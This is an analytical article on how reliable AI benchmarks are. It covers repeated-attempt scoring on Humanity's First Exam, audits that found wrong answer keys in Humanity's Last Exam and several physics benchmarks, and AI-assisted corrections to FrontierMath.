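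This last rule is lenient. Each seed has 20 chances to cause an error, so a question that all five models answer correctly 97% of the time has a 46% chance of qualifying. Being in the benchmark therefore doesn't mean any model lacks the skill.

The final set has 544 prompts in 136 families. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that each family has a seed prompt and three variants, which change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. One public prompt shows a neon sign, and the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word. In another, it must count the coffee mugs "in the forefront" that have no steam rising from them.

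### Nearly always right

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models and gave each family of prompts two scores. The lenient one, family pass@4, gives credit for solving a family at least once. The strict one, family pass^4, requires all 16 answers, four for each prompt, to be right. The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right and scored 100% on the lenient measure, but averaged 85.8% on the strict one. Across all 18 models, the two scores differed by 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

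Some gap between what a model can do and what it does every time is unavoidable. If its mistakes are independent, a model with a 97% chance of solving a task would solve it four times in a row only 89% of the time, and 16 times in a row only 61% of the time. It would fail all four times less than once in a million. The model can do the task, but anyone who saw only one of its mistakes would wrongly conclude that it can't.

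The real mistakes were clustered, however. Faisal reports that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single try. If its errors were independent and equally likely on every prompt, it would pass about 70% of families, but it passed 92.4%. The two scores imply that it got an average of 4.6 of the 16 answers wrong in each family it failed, compared with about 1.2 if its errors were independent.

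This makes the failures more interesting, since they're unlikely to be bad luck. A model that always failed one prompt in a family of four would get four answers wrong out of 16, which is close to the average. That prompt might contain a picture that the model can't read properly, or its answer key might be wrong.

Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* covers agents, which are models that take actions over many steps, often with tools. It also reports a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model. Over 24 months, it found that accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly.

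Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* is more positive, reporting significant progress on the benchmark over the last six months. Some of that progress may come from how the team chose the questions. They only used seeds that at least one of the five models from the spring of 2026 had failed, which lowers those models' scores relative to newer models' scores.

### Mostly a problem of seeing

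About 73% of the wrong answers came from errors of visual perception. The main kinds were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting distinct objects (23%), according to Rojas (2026), *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*.

Part of this concentration comes from the benchmark's make-up, since 316 prompts include an image and 228 don't. After adjusting for this difference, models still made errors about twice as often on prompts with images as on prompts without them, or somewhat more if some of the other errors also involved images.

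Kelly and colleagues found that letting models reason for longer helped far less with visual errors than with text and symbols. That makes sense if the mistake comes before the reasoning. A model that sees five mugs where there are four, or misremembers a melting point, can reason correctly from that mistake and still get the wrong answer. Most of these claimed failures may well be real model errors, but they aren't good evidence of bad reasoning.

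### Who checked the questions

The team restricted the benchmark to tasks with text answers that a grader can judge objectively, and some prompts also specify a format, such as colours separated by semicolons. These restrictions reduce grader errors, but a question can still be ambiguous. For example, two people might reasonably disagree about which mugs are in the forefront.

Human raters provide some protection against wrong answer keys. According to Faisal, at least three out of four independent raters answered each seed in the final set correctly. A wrong key would survive only if three raters made the same mistake as the writer, which is unlikely on questions this simple. But the rule covers only the seeds, and 408 of the 544 prompts are variants. If a writer changes the layout of a picture and forgets to update the key, that one error is enough to fail a whole family.

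Outsiders can look for such errors in only 112 prompts. Google DeepMind keeps the other 432 private so that nobody can train a model on the answers.

The raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. Since at least three of the four were right on every seed, all four must have agreed with the key on about 63% of seeds, and exactly one was wrong on each of the rest. The best models' single-attempt scores are higher, although the two figures may not cover the same prompts. At 90.8%, a person would get four prompts in a row right only about 68% of the time, again assuming independent mistakes. So the benchmark shows that most people get each seed right, which the team needed to call a model's failure surprising, but it doesn't show that people are more reliable than the models.

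### What repetition and variants add

Asking a model the same question several times separates slips from lasting failures, but it doesn't show whether a lasting failure comes from a bad question. Suppose a single run produces eight claimed failures, of which three are slips, three are real gaps in ability and two come from wrong answer keys. If the tester keeps only the questions that the model fails four times out of four, the slips disappear but both wrong keys remain. Their share of the failures rises from two in eight to two in five, as it would rise with any stricter filter.

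Repeating a question is still worthwhile because the tester learns what kind of failure to look for. A model that fails once in 30 attempts can answer the question, but not reliably, so a user could ask several times and take the most common answer. That won't help with a question the model always fails.

Testing close variants of a question can expose a wrong answer key that repeating the question would miss. If the model always fails the original but solves three variants with the same logic, the tester should suspect the original's wording or key, or an odd detail in its picture. If the model fails all four, a real weakness is more likely, provided that the writer hasn't copied the same flaw into each one. In River Crossing, the puzzles with six, seven and eight pairs are close variants that share a flaw. A model would fail them all however often it tried, because the boat is too small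 for any of them to be solved.

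## Humanity's Last Exam: expert questions selected because models failed them

Few people can check the questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark released in January 2025 by the research organisation Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. It has 2,500 public questions in over a hundred subjects, on topics ranging from Biblical Hebrew syllables to hummingbird tendons, and 41% of them are mathematics. The organisers accepted only questions that leading models had failed, and this kind of filter tends to accumulate questions with wrong answer keys.

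### How the organisers chose the questions

According to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions wrote the questions. Most were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. Each contributor supplied a question, a short answer key and a rationale (a written solution). About a quarter of the final questions are multiple choice, with at least five options, and the rest require an exact answer.

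*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, describes the entry rule. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 tried every question, and o1-mini and o1-preview also tried those without images. An exact-answer question could enter only if every model that tried it failed. One model could get a multiple-choice question right, since it might have guessed. If a model reached the right answer through bad reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to modify the question, for instance by changing the number of options.

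The best 50 questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts to submit a question, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed. Review cut these to 6,000 candidates, from which the organisers took the 2,500 public questions and a private set. If 2,300 of the 70,000 submissions, about 3%, had a wrong answer key and the models failed them all, they would make up about 18% of the 13,000 questions sent to review.

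### What the reviewers checked

Reviewers with graduate degrees chose which submissions to review in their own fields. In the first round, each question got one to three reviews, mainly to help the contributor make it precise. In the second, the organisers, along with reviewers they had trained, approved the better questions.

In both rounds, reviewers mainly judged whether a question met the guidelines and did not have to verify a full solution. Phan and colleagues allowed them three to five minutes per review and let them skip checking an answer if that would take more than five. Reviewers were also asked to double-check that the model was wrong, but on a hard question nobody can do that in five minutes without trusting the answer key. Pandit and colleagues' annotators spent about three times as long on a single step of an olympiad solution.

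The organisers recruited students from leading American universities to solve questions in full, in two audits of 200 questions each. The students, question authors and organisers discussed each objection until they agreed. After the first audit, the organisers removed or revised the kinds of questions that had caused trouble, such as those that relied on rounded numbers. They estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers. With a sample of 200, that figure could easily be off by five points in either direction.

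After release, the organisers invited the public to report errors. This "bug bounty" ran until 21 March 2025, and they settled on the final 2,500 questions on 3 April, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*. The best-known outside audit came that July, so the errors it reported probably remained after the clean-up.

### FutureHouse's audit and the organisers' reply

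FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific papers, tried its agent on the exam's biology and chemistry questions and noticed answer keys that looked wrong. It then audited the text-only questions in those subjects and reported that 29 ± 3.7% of the answers conflicted with published literature. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that, for the 321 questions, peer-reviewed work contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, and the other 20% depended on interpretation.

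The agent, called Crow, searched the literature, and independent subject experts also reviewed questions. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* also credits the result to both human review and AI analysis. It makes sense to use an agent to find papers on hundreds of narrow claims, and people to decide whether a paper contradicts the answer key. The margin of error suggests how Crow and the experts may have divided the work. One standard error would be 3.7 points for a random sample of about 150 questions, and 2.5 points for 321. So the 29% may come from experts judging about half of the questions Crow went through, though the margin alone doesn't prove that.

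The organisers then ran their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and put the disagreement rate at about 18%.

| Who checked | Questions | What counted as an error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers, with students | Samples of 200 from the whole exam | An objection that survived discussion with the author | 15.4% |
| FutureHouse | Text-only biology and chemistry | A conflict with published literature | 29% |
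| Organisers | Biology, chemistry and health | An objection that survived several reviewers and the author's reply | about 18% |
| Organisers, same review | Same | One dissenting reviewer | 25% |

The last two rows describe the same review, so the seven-point difference between them comes entirely from the rule for counting an error. The 25% is very close to the bottom of FutureHouse's range. Most of the gap between 18% and 29% therefore seems to come from how many people looked at each question and whether the author could reply.

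*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* gives three reasons for preferring the lower figure. First, in several cases one reviewer knew of evidence the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper, that confirmed the answer key. This is a good argument against relying on a single reviewer. Second, some questions draw on the contributor's own experiments, which outsiders can't look up. This is less convincing as an answer to FutureHouse, because its 29% counts answers that the literature contradicts, and an unpublished result would probably just lack support there. Third, some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible of the given options, but outside reviewers looked for proof that the answer was true on its own. If experts can misread a question this way, it may be ambiguous.

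Letting the author reply can also make the estimate too low. The author often knows the topic best, but has a reason to defend the question because co-authorship and perhaps prize money depend on it. The true share of faulty biology and chemistry questions could well lie between the two estimates.

Even if just 15% to 18% of the answers in the key are wrong, a system that answered every question correctly would score about 82% to 85%. The organisers plan a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling, for when models approach that score.

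### HLE-Verified checks the whole exam

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in *HLE-Verified*, judging each question's problem, answer key and rationale separately. The team works at Alibaba, some of them in the group that makes the Qwen language models.

In the first stage, outside experts marked each part of a question as sound or not. Several leading models then attempted the question, and Zhai and colleagues recorded whether any of eight attempts matched the answer key (pass@8). Internal experts reviewed both kinds of evidence. They passed a question only if they had positive grounds for believing that the problem and the key were correct, so a question with no known flaw could still fail. They passed 668 questions unchanged.

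The second stage dealt with questions that looked flawed but repairable. Two expert teams independently fixed the problem, then the solution, then the answer, without changing what the question was meant to test. Models also proposed repairs, and internal experts then picked one version or combined several, producing 1,143 repaired questions. The remaining 689 are undecided, each labeled with the source of the doubt and the expertise needed to settle it.

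There are 19 error categories. Five concern the problem: ambiguous or contradictory wording, false premises, missing information, conflict with accepted theory, and notation errors that change the meaning. Four concern the answer, which can be incorrect, incomplete, impossible to verify or badly formatted. The other ten concern the rationale and include missing steps and rules applied where they don't hold. Most answer errors were incorrect answers, ranging from about 70% in chemistry to 97% in biology and medicine. In computer science, 95% of the problem errors involved notation or format.

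The share of undecided questions, which may still be sound, varies a lot by field. Zhai and colleagues attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they expected experts could settle the answer. Among the mathematics questions that didn't pass the first stage, they marked 37% of the keys as wrong and only a few as uncertain. For engineering, the humanities and physics, they marked roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the keys as uncertain, although *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports wrong or unphysical keys for 16 of 99 physics questions after a close review.

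### How much the scores changed

The table gives the percentage of text-only questions that each model answered correctly, averaged over five attempts. The last two columns cover only those questions in which Zhai and colleagues changed the problem or the answer key.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, verified version | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
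| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

Every model gained 8 to 12 points on the full set and 30 to 40 on the changed questions. The ranking on the full set stayed the same, and Alibaba's own model gained no more than most of its competitors did.

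These figures also show that not all of the 1,143 repaired questions had wrong keys. If scores on the other questions stayed about the same, the changed questions must make up about 26% of the text-only exam, or roughly 560 questions, because GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on them and 10 points overall. (The same calculation gives 26% for five of the seven models, 24% for Qwen and 29% for DeepSeek.) So in about four out of ten repairs, Zhai and colleagues must have corrected only the rationale, which doesn't affect scores.

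GPT-5.2 failed about 67 of every 100 original questions. Zhai and colleagues later changed about 22 of those 67 questions, and a net 10 failures became correct answers after the repairs. So about a third of GPT-5.2's claimed failures were not established model errors. The share for the other models is between 30% and 35%. These shares are too high if many of the changes only tidied up notation, and too low if many of the undecided questions are faulty.

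### Confidence and faulty questions

Models taking the exam state their confidence in each answer. Calibration error measures how far stated confidence is from the share of answers marked correct, so a model that states 90% confidence but gets 20% right has a large error. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 after the repairs, and the other models' errors also fell.

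Some of the apparent overconfidence on the original exam therefore probably came from flawed questions. But the drop in calibration error is poor evidence that the new keys are right. The error falls whenever a model's confidence stays about the same and more of its answers count as correct, which would also happen if someone replaced correct keys with the model's own mistakes.

Zhai and colleagues also compared each model's confidence before and after they repaired faulty problem statements. Average confidence on the repaired questions rose by 1.8 to 11.1 points, depending on the model, but hardly changed across the full set. Confidence doesn't depend on the answer key, and the increase suggests that unusually low confidence might help to find badly worded questions.

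They say the link with confidence also holds for wrong keys, but this comparison covered only faulty statements. It doesn't show that a key is likely to be wrong when a model confidently disagrees with it. To test that, researchers would need to collect questions where models confidently agreed on an answer that differed from the key, and have experts solve them without seeing the models' answer. Models often confidently disagree with the key on this exam even when the key is right. After the repairs, their calibration errors on the changed questions were still between 27 and 47.

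### Letting models influence the keys

Zhai and colleagues say that they treated model answers only as a reason to look again, and that agreement among models doesn't prove an answer correct. But models had a large part in the repairs. One model received the problem, the answer key, the rationale and earlier models' responses, and had to return the correct answer. Another chose among three candidate repairs, or none. In a further check, a model judged whether the repaired question, answer and reasoning were right. Under their instructions, models had to leave the answer empty or reject the repair if they were unsure. Internal experts made the final decisions, but they could see the models' answers.

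This is risky because models often make the same mistakes, and Lu and colleagues found that AI judges tend to accept mistakes like their own. Suppose 20 of 100 answer keys are wrong, and the models agree on the correct answer to 15 of those questions. Suppose they also agree on a wrong answer to 15 of the 80 questions whose keys are correct. An expert who always sided with the models would fix 15 keys and break 15 others. The broken keys would be very hard to find, because every model that made the same mistake would be marked correct.

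The scores give some reason to worry about this. Based on the 26% estimate, GPT-5.2 scored about 40% on the questions that Zhai and colleagues left unchanged and 52% on the repaired versions of the others. Grok 4.1 scored 24% and 43%. All seven models scored higher on the repaired questions than on the rest, although Gemini 3 Pro's scores differed by only about a point.

The repaired questions may look easier because of the exam's entry rule. A question with a wrong key could get into the exam without being hard, because models that answered it correctly would be marked wrong. Once its key is corrected, it's an ordinary question. The unchanged group also includes the undecided questions, some of which probably still have wrong keys, and these would make that group look harder. But the repaired questions would also look easier if experts had changed some keys to match the models' answers,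 and the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

Readers can check some corrections to the answer key without having to trust their source. One mathematics question asks for the dimension of a space of differential forms, and a standard exact sequence gives it as (*n* + 1)² − (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/2, which simplifies to *n*(*n* + 1)/2. A reader who knows the sequence can confirm the corrected answer in a minute, even if a model suggested it.

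Another repair is more debatable. In speculative decoding, a fast draft model proposes text and a second model accepts or rejects each token. The question asks for the expected acceptance rate in a sanity check where the same model does both jobs. The contributor's answer was slightly less than 1, because graphics chips use different routines for the two jobs and the results differ a little. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, since the two sets of probabilities are identical in theory. They think the original answer confuses theory with engineering noise. But someone who runs this check on real hardware may well see less than 1, and the organisers wanted that kind of practical knowledge from contributors. The question is probably ambiguous, and the new answer is the textbook one, which I would also expect most models to give.

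It is safer to use models' results only to choose which answer keys people check. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) did this with ordinary statistics exams. If no more than one model's answer to a multiple-choice question matched the key, someone checked the key against the original exam materials. They found two wrong keys, both in a high-school exam, and left the keys for the other flagged questions unchanged.

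That is harder to do with HLE. The models failed most of the exam, so the same rule would flag a very large share of it. HLE also has no official exam materials to consult, only the contributor's rationale, and among the questions that didn't pass the first stage, Zhai and colleagues found more invalid rationales than valid ones. As an easy precaution, the experts who make the final decision could write down their own answers before seeing any model's, and the team could publish how often the experts changed their answers afterwards.

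## Physics benchmarks re-graded by physicists

In September 2026, Ansari and colleagues, a Yale-led team, re-examined models' low scores on six physics benchmarks. One was HLE-Physics, the 202 physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam that don't need an image. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol averaged only 47% on these, although physicists who used such models in their own work reported much better results. The team had physicists work out how many of the claimed failures were real.

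The benchmarks UGPhysics and PRISM-Physics take their problems from existing exercises and exams. PHYBench has problems of similar difficulty, up to the level of the Physics Olympiad. Experts wrote new questions for CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and other condensed matter, and for CritPt, which covers most areas of current physics research. Every question has a definite final answer, and the grader ignores how the model reached it.

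### Who reviewed which questions

For HLE-Physics and the three public-source sets (PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics), the reviewers looked only at questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed in a separate run. The model had up to five attempts at each question on HLE-Physics and PHYBench, and one attempt on the other two. Of 502 questions, 250 were claimed failures. Physics PhD students reviewed these in their chosen areas and could skip questions outside their expertise. They first judged the question and its answer key, and the team dropped any question with a flaw in either. When the students judged the model's answers to the remaining questions, they allowed for equivalent formulas and different conventions.

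For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, specialists reviewed questions whether or not the model had answered them correctly. They covered all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark but only 56 of CritPt's 70, because the team lacked experts for the rest. They repaired flawed questions where they could. A repair could correct the answer key or add an assumption needed for a unique answer, but it wasn't supposed to make the physics easier. They excluded one question from CMT-Benchmark and two from CritPt because they found no defensible repair.

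### A rope, four stars and a missing formula

In one PHYBench problem, a rope ties three identical balls together on a smooth surface, and a fourth ball rests on top. Each ball weighs *P*, and the model must find the tension in the rope. GPT-5.6-Sol answered *P*/(3√6), and the key gives √6*P*/18. The two are equal, since multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives √6*P*/18. PHYBench's grading program, which compares how two formulas are built, wrongly gave the answer zero.

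An HLE-Physics question about four stars has a wrong answer in its key. Observers moving relative to one another see different angles between the same stars. One observer sees equal angles between every pair, while another sees stars 1 and 2 at 90° to each other and star 3 at 135° to both. The task is to find (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄) for the second observer. The key gives −√2, but the ratio can't be negative because 1 − cos θ is never negative.

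A change of observer multiplies 1 − cos θ for each pair of stars by one factor per star. The products (1 − cos θ₁₄)(1 − cos θ₂₃) and (1 − cos θ₁₂)(1 − cos θ₃₄) both involve all four stars, so they change by the same factor. They are equal for the first observer, so they are also equal for the second. The correct answer is therefore (1 − cos 90°)/(1 − cos 135°) = 2 − √2, which matches the model's answer. The reviewer found that the question's author had the right formula but made an error in the final arithmetic.

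One CritPt challenge is to find the lowest energy of a system of interacting spins with a coupling strength of 1, but the original wording didn't include the formula for the energy. Physicists use two conventions for the quantity representing each spin, and these differ by a factor of two. Each term in the formula multiplies two of these quantities, so the answers differ by a factor of four. The reviewer repaired the challenge by adding the formula and left the question unchanged.

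### Twelve model errors in 250 claimed failures

| Benchmark | Claimed failures | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

On the three public-source sets, the reviewers traced 148 of 152 claimed failures to the benchmark or the grader. Including HLE-Physics, the total is 238 of 250, or 95%. Nearly all the grader errors came from PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which compare formulas using fixed rules. UGPhysics adds a language model as a second grader.

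Reviewers also examined 50 CMT-Benchmark questions and 56 CritPt challenges. They found 30 benchmark errors and two model errors in CMT-Benchmark, and 21 benchmark errors and five model errors in CritPt. Ansari and colleagues add these to the table's figures and report that 63% of 308 error cases were benchmark errors. The combined total is hard to interpret because it mixes claimed failures with flawed questions that the model may have answered correctly. The 250 claimed failures are a better basis for judging how often answers were rightly rejected.

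The 86 flawed questions are 43% of HLE-Physics, far above the exam organisers' estimate of 15.4% for the whole exam. The physicists used a broader definition of error, which includes missing assumptions even if the answer key is right under the intended reading. But *The Answer Is Not the Argument* found a much smaller share of bad keys in its review of physics questions, so these 86 verdicts deserve some scrutiny.

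### How far to trust the reviewers' labels

Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 claimed failures and chose the same label for 140, or 71%. Two people labelling at random, in the proportions of the final totals, would agree about 47% of the time. A third review settled the 56 disagreements.

In 34 of those disagreements, one reviewer reported a benchmark error and the other a grader error, so neither attributed the failure to the model. In the other 22, one reviewer did. If the team had classified all 22 as model errors, the total would have been between 22 and 34 instead of 12, still at most 14% of the claimed failures. So the main finding doesn't depend on how the team settled these disagreements, although the exact number of model errors does.

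A bigger concern is that the reviewers saw the model's response and a preliminary review written by an AI, along with the question and the key. A tired reviewer with 30 questions may find it easier to agree with a fluent derivation than to solve the problem from scratch. Two reviewers may also agree because they read the same AI review. The team says that human experts made or verified every final label, but it would be easier to judge the AI's influence if some reviewers had worked without it.

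This matters much less for grader errors, because anyone can check that two formulas are equal. It matters most for HLE-Physics, where 13 disagreements were about whether the question or the model was at fault.

### Why the scores rose

The table shows GPT-5.6-Sol's average accuracy before and after the audit. The fourth column gives the highest score the model could have reached if the team had only removed questions, without changing any grade. This score assumes that the team kept every question the model had originally answered correctly.

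| Benchmark | Questions, before → after | Score before | Highest score from removal alone | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% | 30% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0% | 18% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% | 100% | 92.1% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% | 82% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% | 62% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% | 42% | 87.5% |

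On HLE-Physics, the model's original score of 47.3% on 202 questions is about 95.5 correct answers, and its corrected score of 78.7% on the remaining 116 is about 91. The model therefore had no more answers accepted after the audit than before, and its score rose by 31 points because the team excluded 86 questions. That is fair if all 86 were flawed, but the rise depends entirely on the verdicts that they were.

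On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, removing questions explains at most five points of the score increase. Most of the increase came from replacing the grading programs with a language model that compares each answer with the key. The reviewers' labels suggest that the new grader was not too generous. For each of the 74 questions remaining in PRISM-Physics, the original grader or a reviewer had accepted the model's answer, whereas the new grader passed 94.6% of answers in a fresh run.

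The old PHYBench grader also distorted comparisons between models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was 20 points ahead of GPT-5.6-Sol before the correction and about level with it afterwards. Much of the lead seems to have come from how the two models wrote their formulas.

For CMT-Benchmark, the team used the same grader before and after the review and removed only one question, so the gain comes mainly from repairs to the questions. Some repairs may have made questions easier. One multiple-choice question about a simple model of magnetism asked whether the system has a certain kind of transition, but didn't state that one of the magnetic fields had to be zero. The repaired version states this condition, so the AI model no longer has to notice it. The reviewer also changed the answer key from two true statements to three. GPT-5.6-Sol missed one of the three on the original question but got all three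 on the repaired one.

### The answers that nobody audited

On the first four benchmarks, reviewers did not check the 252 questions on which the model's answers had been marked correct. If the answer key was wrong and the model made the same mistake, the error still raised its score. This could easily happen on the public-source sets, where the model may have seen the published answer in training.

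The model had passed 104 of the 116 remaining HLE-Physics questions in the separate run. If even 10 of those 104 had wrong keys that the model always matched, correcting them would lower its score from 78.7% to 70%.

Specialists checked every question in CMT-Benchmark, so its results give a rough idea of how often a model's accepted answers are to flawed questions. GPT-5.6-Sol was originally marked correct on an average of 30.5 of the 50 questions, but the specialists considered only 20 questions sound. At least a third of its accepted answers were therefore to flawed questions. Many of these flaws were probably harmless, since a model can guess what an ambiguous question means. Ansari and colleagues also say that the model often reached the right solution despite a wrong answer key. Still, a team that reviews only failures will miss many flawed questions.

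Auditing only the questions that one model failed can also favour that model. The audit removed a flawed question from every model's test if GPT-5.6-Sol had failed it, but kept the question if only other models had failed it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was level with GPT-5.6-Sol on HLE-Physics before the audit and three points behind afterwards. This selection may explain some of the gap.

### CritPt without the official key

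*Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) introduced CritPt, a physics benchmark made up of unpublished problems. The best model scored 5.7%, or about 10% with coding tools. These low scores had seemed especially credible. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says each challenge received more than 40 hours of expert review on average.

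The official answers are private and the benchmark's grading server returns only a total score, so reviewers had to solve each challenge themselves and compare the model's answers with their own. Against the reviewers' answers, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on all 56 challenges before any questions were repaired. Repairing questions and excluding two challenges added only five points.

Selection can't explain a result this high. The original score of 32.3% on 70 challenges is about 22.6 correct answers. Even if all of those were among the 56 reviewed challenges, the score on those 56 would be only 40%. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the remaining difference to evaluation, and suspect the same kinds of grader errors they found elsewhere.

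Tools may also account for some of the rise in GPT-5.6-Sol's score. The original score comes from the *CritPt Benchmark* results page of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The company ran the challenges without an agent harness, the software that lets a model use tools, whereas the Yale-led team gave GPT-5.6-Sol tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro is a better comparison because the team ran it without tools. Its score rose from 17.7% to 54.6%. Removing questions could have raised it to 23% at most, so better answer keys, grading and question wording probably account for most of the rise.

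The new keys could be wrong too. Only one specialist worked on each challenge, and the rules allowed AI tools if the specialist independently verified the result. The CritPt team could check the new keys against its own.

In a separate check for Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, experts corrected 31 of CritPt's 71 problem statements (44%) because of missing information, ambiguity or typos. The Yale-led team found benchmark errors in a similar share, 38%, of the challenges it reviewed. Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on the corrected version of CritPt. However, Anthropic was testing its own model and used another of its models, Claude Opus 4.8, as the judge.

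### What the model still gets wrong

After the corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol got at most one of four attempts right on 45 of the 462 remaining questions. The reported scores imply that it failed 26 of these all four times. Nineteen of the 45 came from HLE-Physics. The model had passed at least seven of those 19 in the separate run, so no reviewer had checked their answer keys during the audit.

Sometimes the model did the physics correctly but answered a different question. On a problem about particle interactions, it found the three required "symmetry factors", 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals instead of the factors. This is an understandable mistake, because physicists divide by these factors in calculations. On a problem about light passing through two slits, it used a wavelength despite instructions to leave it out.

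Other failures better fit the strict definition of a reasoning failure, because the conclusion didn't follow. One question about electrons on a lattice allowed for the case where they can't move between sites. The model recognized that the electrons could still form pairs in that case, but wrongly accepted that the system would be a superconductor. In a CritPt challenge, it ignored the possibility that some parameters were complex numbers, which can change the sign of the result.

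The model also used correct results in the wrong setting. When a projectile explodes in flight, the centre of mass of the fragments follows a simple path. In all four attempts, the model applied this rule to the places where the fragments landed. But fragments may land at different times, so their landing places don't show where they all were at any one moment.

These failures are much more informative than a rejected square root, but they come from questions with known answers. The team also had AI agents work on several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents didn't fully solve any of them.

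### The benchmarks' authors revise their questions

The CritPt team has released a revised version of the benchmark, though it isn't clear whether the audit prompted it. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the team and other physicists reviewed all 70 challenges to correct errors, typos and missing information. They also made the grading more robust, and the company re-graded every model in November 2026. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam have also released HLE-Diamond, a smaller version with 1,000 cleaned and refined questions.

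When the new CritPt came out, seven leading models solved 30 of its 70 challenges in all five attempts, so each scored at least 43%. The best score on the original version is still 35.7%. This supports the claim that the original understated what models can do, although being able to run code on the new version also helps them.

Artificial Analysis has since dropped those 30 challenges from its main index, leaving the 40 harder ones. Like other filters that keep only questions models fail, this raises the share of flawed questions, if there are any. Three questions with wrong answer keys would make up 4% of the full 70 but 7.5% of the remaining 40.

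## AI auditors of answer keys: FrontierMath and Auto Benchmark Audit

Few teams can afford to have specialists re-solve every disputed question, as the Yale-led team did in physics. A cheaper option is an AI auditor, a language model that looks for errors in questions, answer keys and grading programs rather than in another model's answers. The auditor can be wrong, so someone still has to check how many of the errors it flags are real and how many it missed.

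### From 7% to 42%

FrontierMath is a benchmark of original mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for Epoch AI, with funding from OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. A model submits a short Python program that returns its answer.

According to *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI estimated when it first released FrontierMath that 7% of the problems had fatally ambiguous wording or mistakes in the answer key or grading program. At that rate, about 25 of 350 problems would be faulty.

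On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid and held back new scores until people had finished a thorough review. It released version 2 on 12 June.

| | Problems in version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Share corrected or removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
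| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

Problems in Tier 4, the hardest tier, were about as likely as the others to be faulty, but much harder to repair. Epoch AI removed 7 of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4 and only 5 of the 128 in the lower tiers.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that every model's score rose while the rankings stayed similar. The old scores therefore included many false failures. Before the correction, GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 50% of the problems in Tiers 1–3, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. If it failed every faulty problem, about 85% of its recorded failures were on faulty problems. If it failed faulty and sound problems at the same rate, the share was 43%. The true share is probably in between, since models sometimes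 match the key on faulty problems too.

The first estimate may have been so low partly because, as with Humanity's Last Exam, reviewers had to trust the problem's writer unless they redid hours of work. By 2026 models could solve about half the problems, so a mismatch between a model's answer and the key had become a reasonable sign that the key was wrong. This would mean that AI auditors are least useful on problems no model can solve.

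### What the FrontierMath figures leave open

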